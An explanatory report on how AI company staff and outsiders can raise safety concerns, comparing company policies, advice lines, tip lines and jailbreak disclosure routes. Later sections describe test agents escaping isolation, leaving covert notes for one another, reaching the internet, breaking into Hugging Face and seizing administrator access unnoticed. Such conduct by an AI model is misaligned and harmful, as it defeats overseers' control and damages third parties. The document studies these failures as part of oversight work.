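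According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state AI laws that are less strict than it. That would be safer for employees, but it is not always clear which law is stricter. SB 53 protects far fewer people than Grassley's bill would, but it lets them ask a judge for a temporary order while their case continues. A court might strike down SB 53's employee protections if it compared the laws as a whole, but keep the temporary orders if it compared them clause by clause.

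## Where can an AI employee take a concern today?

The engineer who found the open connection can't wait for Congress to act. Her managers have refused to close it, and in December 2026 she could take her concern to another office in her company, an independent adviser or the authorities. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies, reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. All six people had tried internal channels before going outside their companies. Six well-known cases can't show what most employees do, but they suggest that the design of company channels matters even to people who later go public.

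### OpenAI's Integrity Line

In a post explaining its latest rules, OpenAI (2026) says its Integrity Line has accepted anonymous reports at any hour since April 2024. The rules are in the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January and which covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under the policy, contractors should normally go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

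The policy treats reports of misconduct very differently from reports of AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. Barring unusual circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days.

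Under OpenAI's policy, an AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This is much broader than California's SB 53 because the harm does not have to be catastrophic. The compliance team consults experts and asks whether "the right decision makers" are deciding the matter with enough information. The policy states that this review is not "a formal investigation". The team can leave the decision as it is or take it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a safety committee of the board. The main policy sets no deadline for the review, although California law entitles covered employees who report anonymously to monthly updates.

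So the review focuses more on how managers reached a decision than on whether it was right. If the engineer worked at OpenAI, the compliance team could conclude that her managers had the authority and the facts they needed, and the connection would stay open. She would have a better chance if she could show that her managers had never seen the tests in which the model broke into simulated hospital networks.

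The same lapse can also count as either a safety concern or misconduct. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's plan for managing severe risks, as a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of an AI safety policy as misconduct. An employee who notices a skipped test may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose. If she has evidence that someone did, she should include it in her report, because only a misconduct report comes with an investigator and a date.

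OpenAI promises that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anonymous senders, and the compliance team can send them questions through the line. The 2024 letter's signatories wanted staff to be able to verify such a promise, but the policy gives staff no way to do so.

As written, the ban on retaliation is fairly strong. It covers subtle treatment, such as isolating someone who raised a concern, and managers who violate the ban can lose their jobs. It does not cover "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some such exception, since raising a concern shouldn't protect an employee from criticism of unrelated poor work, but a manager could also use it to pass off retaliation as performance management.

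Under OpenAI's policy, staff may go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. The policy mentions the California Attorney General's hotline, including for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". It gives no similar freedom to contact newspapers or independent safety organisations, apart from the limited exceptions in EU law. Unauthorised disclosure of confidential information counts as misconduct, which the company expects other staff to report. Colleagues could therefore use the Integrity Line, which also takes warnings about models, to report an employee for talking to a journalist.

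Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The January policy puts the compliance team in charge of the line, but that team also works for OpenAI, and company lawyers still handle some reports.

### The policies of other companies

For a time, OpenAI was the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy, and AIWI notes that it published the policy only after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic has since published a policy that covers breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that this framework promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the executive who oversees it, and a way to reach board members if the report was about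 that executive. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own. Google's code of conduct tells staff where they can raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but more detailed rules are internal. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot read. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta was also developing a procedure for AI risks that would let staff report anonymously. All reports under this procedure would eventually reach Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. Both could act on a warning, but the warning might be about a decision one of them had made.

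xAI has no public policy either, although it says that its staff can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Microsoft's safety framework relies on the company's existing channels, which Stelling and colleagues describe as offering anonymity and protection from retaliation.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, sent the companies a questionnaire and published their answers in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that their policies explicitly covered misleading statements to regulators, outside evaluators or the public about AI capabilities. OpenAI did not select that option, and xAI selected only violations of law. If those answers were accurate, an employee who learned that her company had shown an evaluator only its favourable results would have had a clearer way to report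 it at Anthropic or Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or xAI.

The table shows what each company has made public and the Future of Life Institute's grade, out of 10, for the quality of the company's policy. The 2025 grades come from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | What is public | Grade, late 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
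| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy and reporting line | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | General statement about protections | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Description of channels in its safety framework | Not graded | Not graded |

### What the grades measure

The institute scored each policy on 29 items, such as whether it protects former employees and whether staff can appeal against the outcome of an investigation. It gave zero for any item it had no information on, so a company can raise its grade by answering the questionnaire, even if nothing changes for its staff. Meta's grade more than doubled after it submitted answers in 2026, and it is hard to tell how much of that increase came from a better policy.

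Relying on questionnaires can also favour companies that publish less. Google scored 10 for protecting people who go to the media after other channels have failed, while Anthropic scored zero. The institute cited Google's own questionnaire as its source, but it could check Anthropic's answers against a published policy.

OpenAI's grade seems to contain a mistake. The institute gave the company zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the January policy describes it. The published average weights five groups of items equally, so full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's grade from 5.4 to about 5.6. But OpenAI also received full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, which it promises only for reports of misconduct. If the institute had graded only the handling of AI safety concerns and given zero for both deadlines, the corrected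 grade would fall to about 4.8. The small gaps between the top three companies therefore mean very little.

Stelling and colleagues, in a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, ranked the companies very differently. They gave Anthropic 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. They graded the promises in each company's safety framework, but OpenAI's ban on retaliation is in a separate document. xAI did well because its framework mentions whistleblower protections, though the company has published few details of how they work. An employee choosing where to report would learn more from OpenAI's policy than from either grade.

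Neither set of grades shows what happens to reports. The institute gave all nine companies it assessed a zero for measuring results, such as how long investigations take and how many people suffer retaliation. It cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are more open about their reporting systems, for example by publishing annual statistics. A company-wide total from Microsoft would still reveal little about AI concerns unless the company counted them separately.

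A company's behaviour can also undermine a reasonable policy. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. An engineer at Meta might reasonably take her case as a warning about how the company treats its critics, even though the case did not begin with a report about a dangerous model.

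### Asking an expert before reporting

An employee who does not trust her company, or is unsure whether she has anything to report, can use *Third Opinion*, an advice line run by AIWI. It resembles the hotline Kevin Frazier proposed, except that users submit written questions and AIWI looks for suitable experts for each one.

The employee opens an online form through Tor, a network that hides where she is connecting from, and asks a question without including confidential information. AIWI chooses independent experts with her, sends them the question and passes their answers back through an encrypted tool. She can stop there, and AIWI hopes most people's worries will end at this stage. If hers do not, it can refer her to legal organisations that specialise in whistleblowing and help her find funding for advice. Where the law allows, it also introduces the experts to her lawyers, who may know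 employment law but not understand the model.

The engineer might ask, "How dangerous is it to test a model with strong hacking skills on a network that can reach the internet?" An expert could answer without knowing where she worked. Adding the model's test scores would make the question more useful, but only a few companies have such models, so the expert might guess which one employed her. AIWI describes the legal organisations as privileged, but a court might not treat her question to the expert the same way.

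*Launching Third Opinion* argues that the service also helps companies, because people might otherwise leak an issue just to find out whether it matters. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, a press release issued under AIWI's former name, invited questions about subjects from cybersecurity weaknesses to political bias and lobbying. This broad scope suits an advice line, since it does a company no harm when an expert tells an employee that her worry is unfounded.

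AIWI's descriptions of Third Opinion do not include how many people have used it, how long they waited or how many later saw a lawyer.

### Psst and the fear of going first

Psst, another nonprofit project, offers AI workers in any country a "digital safe" for storing and submitting evidence. Reports can go to regulators, academic researchers or public interest groups, depending on the concern, according to Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, which summarises reporting by Rest of World. Psst works with trusted intermediaries who judge whether a report is credible without revealing who sent it.

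A service like Psst could be especially useful to someone in a country with weak whistleblower laws. But Psst encourages people to submit internal emails, test results and meeting notes, and an employee could lose her job for copying them. OpenAI's policy, for example, treats taking documents outside company systems as misconduct unless the law protects it. An employee should therefore speak to a lawyer before uploading anything, even if the platform keeps her name secret.

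A digital safe can also make it less frightening to be the first to speak. It could hold an employee's account until a colleague deposited one about the same problem, and no one would approach a regulator before then. Her employer would find it harder to dismiss two independent accounts as one person's grievance.

The chance of a match depends heavily on how many people know about the problem. Suppose each of them has an independent 10% chance of making a deposit. If five people know and the engineer deposits her account, the probability that at least one of the other four does the same is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If twenty people know, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. Matching would work best for problems that are widely known inside a company. If only a few people know, the safe would probably hold the report indefinitely, so it would need a way to release urgent warnings without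 a match.

Developments Today gives no figures on how many AI workers have used Psst.

Neither AIWI nor Psst is neutral on policy. Both contributed to the Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, which urges Congress to pass Senator Grassley's bill. Their involvement does not make their advice worse, but an AI company could cite it to question a report that came through them.

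### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most powerful general-purpose models, runs the EU's whistleblower tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously, and officials can use the tool's secure inbox to ask for missing details, such as which version of a model failed a test, without learning the sender's name.

The engineer would need to explain which duty under the AI Act her company had breached. The EU's whistleblower law protects people who report to EU institutions, but it may not protect her from an American employer if she works in California. There seem to be no public figures on how many reports the office has received through the tool or what it has done with them.

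### The New York and California attorneys general

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert asking AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices in the development of AI products (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Anyone with relevant inside knowledge can use her office's whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wish. The alert did not mention a particular company or investigation.

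The portal is a tip line, and Attorney General James can sue companies that break the law. From 1 January 2027, she can enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. A broken safety promise that an employee reports before then may not yet violate the Act. But James can already enforce New York's data security law, and according to Mondaq, she also plans to use the federal law against hacking.

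The hacking law could help the engineer if a model broke into other organisations' computers during a test, though the company might argue that no person intended the break-in. It would help less if the connection was open but the model had not yet broken in. The data security law might help if the test network also held New Yorkers' personal information.

A tip that does not lead to a lawsuit could still help preserve evidence. A company that expects an investigation may have to keep its records, including the logs that show what happened.

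On 17 November, James announced a unit to lead enforcement of AI safety laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that it will also develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise for investigations across her office. That expertise could address one of the main weaknesses of an AI tip line, that an official may not understand the evidence. But it is unclear how many technical staff the unit will have, or whether tips from the portal will go straight to them.

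California's attorney general also has a whistleblower hotline. According to OpenAI's policy, it takes reports of possible violations of state and federal law, including SB 53. Neither state appears to have published figures on reports from AI employees yet, but California's attorney general must start publishing information about the reports in 2027.

An employee who suspects that her company misled investors can also use the SEC's tip line. The SEC's statistics do not show how many tips concern AI safety.

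The table compares the main channels outside the company with the two published company policies.

| Channel | Kind | Who receives the concern | What the sender can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Company channel | The compliance team | An investigation of misconduct, with an update normally within 30 days; a review of safety concerns, with no deadline |
| Anthropic's policy | Company channel | The executive in charge of the safety framework, or board members if the report is about that executive | Anonymity and protection from retaliation |
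| Third Opinion | Advice line | AIWI, then independent experts | Answers to a question, and a referral to lawyers if she wants one |
| Psst | Independent reporting platform | Psst and trusted intermediaries | Secure storage, and possible referral to a regulator, researcher or public interest group |
| European AI Office's tool | Tip line | Officials who oversee the AI Act | Follow-up questions and progress updates through a secure inbox |
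| New York's portal | Tip line | The state attorney general | Confidentiality, but no promise that the office will act |
| California's hotline | Tip line | The state attorney general | Possible investigation of a violation; no clear power to stop a danger that breaks no law |

None of them is a safety reporting system like aviation's.

### Do AI staff know and trust these channels?

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know about their companies' whistleblowing systems. It also reports that insiders repeatedly asked how they could get an expert's opinion without revealing secrets. These findings are plausible, but they come partly from conversations with people who chose to talk to a whistleblowing organisation, and AIWI does not say how many there were. Too little training may be part of the problem. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index,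 only Meta scored anything for training staff to use its reporting system.

A larger, anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could provide better evidence. It asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up and which channels they could use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its survey page does not list a sample size or results.

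AIWI has to check that survey respondents work for AI companies without finding out who they are. It recruits people in several ways, some of which indicate where they work, and asks about details that only an insider should know. It also looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people complete the survey. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but later says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". It may mean that it records how people move through the questions and not their internet addresses, but a survey for people worried about being identified should be clearer.

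Even honest survey answers could mislead if the people who respond are not representative of the staff. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a company to run an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees agree and 400 do not. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second respond, only 60 of the 140 respondents, or 43%, will agree. But if frightened staff avoid the survey, so that 20% of the first group and 10% of the second respond, 120 of 160 respondents, or 75%, will agree. The company would then pass the institute's test even though only 60% of its staff feel safe.

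## How can people outside the companies report?

Most of these channels are for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders usually have less to fear from the developer because it can't fire them. But they also know less about its models, and they may have broken a contract to learn what they do know.

### What outsiders can find out

Some outsiders learn of a danger because they are its victims. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Hugging Face's staff could examine those systems without asking OpenAI for anything.

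Anyone can test a publicly available model. Researchers often look for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful requests. Companies also invite some outside evaluators to test models before release, so these evaluators may see a dangerous result months before the public could.

But outsiders probably miss a lot. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it alleged that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and it depends on what counts as losing control.

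Outsiders can have excellent evidence of a problem without knowing how often it occurs. Harry Markopolos, for example, used market data to work out that Bernard Madoff's returns were impossible. A researcher with a working jailbreak is in an even better position, because an official can try the jailbreak.

### Terms of service, hacking laws and contracts

Suppose a university researcher finds a prompt that makes several companies' chatbots explain how to produce a nerve agent. Entering the prompt probably broke each company's terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account. The companies could sue her or close her accounts, which would end her research. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer, partly because they lack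 legal protection.

She might also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer did not break it by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was improper. Asking a public chatbot a forbidden question is therefore unlikely to be a crime under this law. The risk would be greater if she used a flaw to get into a company's internal systems.

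Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and the policy covers only research into security flaws, so a test of whether a chatbot gives racist medical advice might not qualify.

Contracts can restrict the researcher even more. Some companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, and make participants sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for its biological weapons bounty: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Under Anthropic's equivalent terms, participants need the company's consent to disclose a flaw, even one it has already fixed. If the researcher reports her prompt to one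 company under such terms, she may not be free to warn the others.

Companies have good reason to want a jailbreak kept secret until they fix it, since criminals could use it, but much less reason to keep a researcher silent forever. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the agreements should permanently bar researchers from publishing harmful outputs and full prompts, but let them describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time under their proposal.

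The table shows the routes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave found for reporting a jailbreak in August 2026.

| Company | Route | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | The same |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model | Open to anyone, unpaid; researchers can publish after agreeing the timing, and can tell other companies |
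| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | No promise to act, and no way to describe the technique |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None; its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | |

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the xAI address and attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may still have acted on the report, but a researcher who gets no other response can't tell whether it is safe to publish.

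Anthropic opened its more generous cyber programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently from weapons jailbreaks more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. That is plausible, although the company may also consider weapon recipes too dangerous to discuss under looser terms.

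### Reporting an incident to California

An outsider who doesn't trust the developer can report to the state. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The law defines these incidents in almost the same way as in its employee protections, with the same clauses on loss of control, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developer. But under this definition, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, not if it only damages property.

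The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also the same, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. CalMatters (2025) reported criticism that the definition leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination.

The researcher's nerve-agent prompt almost certainly would not qualify either. It shows that an incident could happen, but nobody has been hurt and no model has deceived its developer. If a criminal later used the same prompt to kill one person, the death might still not qualify, because the developer would not have lost control of the model in the ordinary sense and the attack would be far too small to be a catastrophe.

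A report must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. An outsider may struggle to provide the last two. For example, Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not whether they had deceived OpenAI.

In January 2026, lawyers writing for Mondaq found that Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system and offered only contact details. The office has since opened a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs people to the same place.

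Under SB 53, the office must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. This is understandable, since anyone can fill in the form and a campaign could overwhelm the staff with complaints. But it could lead officials to neglect reports of problems that developers haven't told them about. The SEC's staff discounted Markopolos partly because he was an outsider, and the law would let California's officials leave a similar report unread.

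The law does not require the office to reply to the sender. The office, like the attorney general, can pass reports on to other parts of government. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so unread public reports would not appear.

Public reports may be most useful as a check on developers. If an outsider reports an incident and the developer doesn't, officials have a reason to ask when the developer found out and whether it missed its 15-day deadline. An outsider can strengthen this check by also writing to the developer, which would then find it hard to deny that it knew.

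### The break-in that did not count

The state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident clearly did not fit, since nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception is more arguable. The agents had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but that does not necessarily mean they deceived the developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047.

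Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known AI incident of 2026, apparently had nothing to report under California's AI law, though it could still tell the police or the attorney general about the break-in. California sued OpenAI in November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. NPR reported that the complaint also mentioned later incidents, including some that outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

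OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring might help a developer notice the next break-in sooner, but it would not help the next victim use the public form unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

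*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, says California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage information about AI incidents. It also argues that the state must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office should at least know the argument.

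The obvious reform would be to let people report near misses as well as disasters, and to have someone look briefly at every report before deciding which to investigate. The Department of Technology already invites individuals to comment on the law, but it is only required to review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

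### Telling every developer at once

A researcher who reports a flaw mainly wants the companies to fix it. In 2025 more than 30 AI researchers, led by Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, proposed a system for reporting such flaws. Longpre described existing practice as "a little bit of the Wild West", according to the MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

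Their proposal has three parts, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises. A standard form would give whoever receives a report enough detail to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. A safe harbour would protect people who test models in good faith, provided they avoided harming users, protected privacy and reported responsibly. Developers would promise not to sue them (legal safe harbour) or ban their accounts (technical safe harbour). A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each flaw to every developer it affected and track their responses.

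The coordinator matters in this kind of safety reporting system because AI flaws often transfer between models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on others built in similar ways. Today, a researcher who wanted to report it to every affected company would have to find the right inbox and fill in a different form for each one. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

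Zhu and colleagues have built a tool, FLARE-AI, that produces one report for all the organisations that should receive it. It has six required questions and up to 30 optional ones, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case. When they released it in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Researchers could download a report for the rest, but had to send it themselves.

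Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. Suppose each organisation that receives a jailbreak has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before a fix is ready. If twelve organisations receive it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. A coordinator could reduce the risk by sending a general description first, and the exact prompt only to developers whose models seemed vulnerable. Telling only one company is also risky, because criminals may find the flaw on their own while the other companies don't know about it.

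The safe harbour is harder to design, because a company may be unable to tell a researcher from a terrorist when both ask its model for the same dangerous instructions. It could register researchers in advance, but this would exclude people who find a flaw by accident. Those people need a promise that the company will not punish them for reporting, even if it restricts further testing. A company also cannot protect researchers from prosecution, or from action by another company whose model they tested.

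The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software security flaws since 1988. It accepts reports, helps the affected companies fix the flaws and publishes advice afterwards. Researchers traditionally kept quiet for a few months and were then free to publish, which gave companies a deadline. AI flaws fit this model less well, because a jailbreak may still work after someone rewords it. Google told researchers that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

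They want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade each jailbreak's severity. Developers now grade jailbreaks themselves, often by secret criteria, and a low grade spares them embarrassment. A company might even prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record of the danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. That gives him an interest in how developers treat testers, but also unusually direct experience of the problem.

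Developers may already tell each other about some flaws privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members use the agreement. A researcher who reports a flaw to one member therefore can't assume that the others will learn of it.

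### What outside evaluators owe the public

Evaluators who test unreleased models know much more than other outsiders, but they depend on the developer for access. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at many companies, finds that developers listen to its results but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act.

SB 53 requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model for catastrophic risk, but the statement may not include whether the evaluators thought the model was safe. An evaluator whose findings the company misrepresents may have evidence that it broke the law. But the law's ban on gagging contracts covers only the developer's own safety staff, so a court might enforce her non-disclosure agreement if she reported the company. Evaluators would do better to insist, before they start testing, that their agreements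 allow reports to the authorities.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review the largest AI developers and their models. The evaluators would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also let the department ask a judge to halt a dangerous model. It is an early, private draft and competes with several other proposals.

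A duty to report could protect an evaluator better than a right to report. A developer would find it harder to blame her for a warning that the law required, or to replace her with a registered evaluator who would promise to keep quiet. But if the law let the developer choose its evaluator, it could still prefer one who didn't look very hard and so would find less to report.

The word "imminent" may also exclude many of her most important results. Suppose she finds that an unreleased model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The danger may be imminent if the developer plans to release the model next week. But if the developer has set no release date, she may have no duty to report, although officials would have more time to act.

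The 72-hour deadline creates a different problem, because a surprising result may come from a mistake in the test. If repeating the test takes two weeks, she must either report something that may be wrong or argue that she has not yet found a risk. Congress could let evaluators file a preliminary report and correct it later, much as SB 53 lets developers amend their incident reports.

### Contact lines for AI agents

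In September 2026, two services opened that let AI agents report other agents to humans, Euronews reported. Nobody has yet shown that agents will use them when it matters. In the Hugging Face attack, a few agents considered raising the alarm but none did, according to RBC-Ukraine's *"Гаряча лінія" для штучного інтелекту*. Agents did better in a Google DeepMind experiment, where 24 reported cheating and 14 cheated. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* warns that an agent can be mistaken and that someone could manipulate its reports, so people would have to check them. The mathematician Lionel Levine also fears that training agents to watch one another could lead to automated mass surveillance, and would rather developers taught them to cooperate.

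## What have warnings from AI staff achieved, and where do they fail?

A warning about an AI system prevents harm only if someone notices the danger, speaks up, and reaches a recipient who understands the warning, has the power to act on it, and acts in time. Hotlines and laws against retaliation mainly help people speak up and reach the right recipient, but a warning can still fail after that. Harry Markopolos, for example, reached the SEC with his evidence against Bernard Madoff, but several of the staff who handled it did not understand it.

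One weak step can make a warning unlikely to succeed. Suppose a warning has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first five steps, but only a 20% chance that the recipient acts in time. Its overall chance of success is 0.9⁵ × 0.2, or about 12%. A hotline that raised one of the 90% steps to 100% would increase this only to 13%, while doubling the chance that the recipient acts in time would increase it to 24%.

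### What OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

In spring and summer 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models that it meant to keep off the internet. Many of the agents were also supposed to work alone. But they found they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and later got Artifactory to send internet requests for them. The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details of OpenAI's technical report from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

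| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | A team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | On-call staff traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue |
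| 4–8 July | Overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage | Opened a security incident, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and rebuilt the message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Detected the agents, began stopping the tests, and told Hugging Face and then the public |

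A team at OpenAI noticed part of the problem about six weeks before the attack. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board. They removed exposed passwords and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to wipe the board, and then restarted the tests.

The alert of 27 June did reach people who knew about the board, two weeks before the attack. They presumably had the authority to stop the test, since they decided that it did not need stopping. They seem to have misunderstood what was happening. An agent that leaves notes in a software store can look like a nuisance to someone who does not know that other agents have already used the same store to get onto the internet.

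The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the agents as hacking for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because different people saw parts of the activity but nobody put them together.

No evidence suggests that anyone in this sequence kept quiet out of fear, so stronger protection against retaliation might have made no difference. OpenAI would probably have gained more from a rule requiring staff to report any forbidden internet access to a named person who can halt the test. The company has not explained whether the team that noticed the activity in May told anyone else, and it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs.

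Outsiders cannot easily check this account. OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to the week of the attack, as The Indian Express reported. For May and June, when people missed the warnings, the public relies mostly on OpenAI's own report. In it, OpenAI admits, against its own interest, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

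### The emails about monitoring

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack (the full article appears in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). In emails that the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

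The emails, as the newspaper described them, were about monitoring in general and did not mention Artifactory, a message board or a plan to attack another company. The article gives no exact date for them. If "months before" means at least two months before the July attack, the employees wrote before the agents left their first note on 12 May, so they could not have been describing that failure. Staff also asked about weaknesses in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, but the article does not identify the software.

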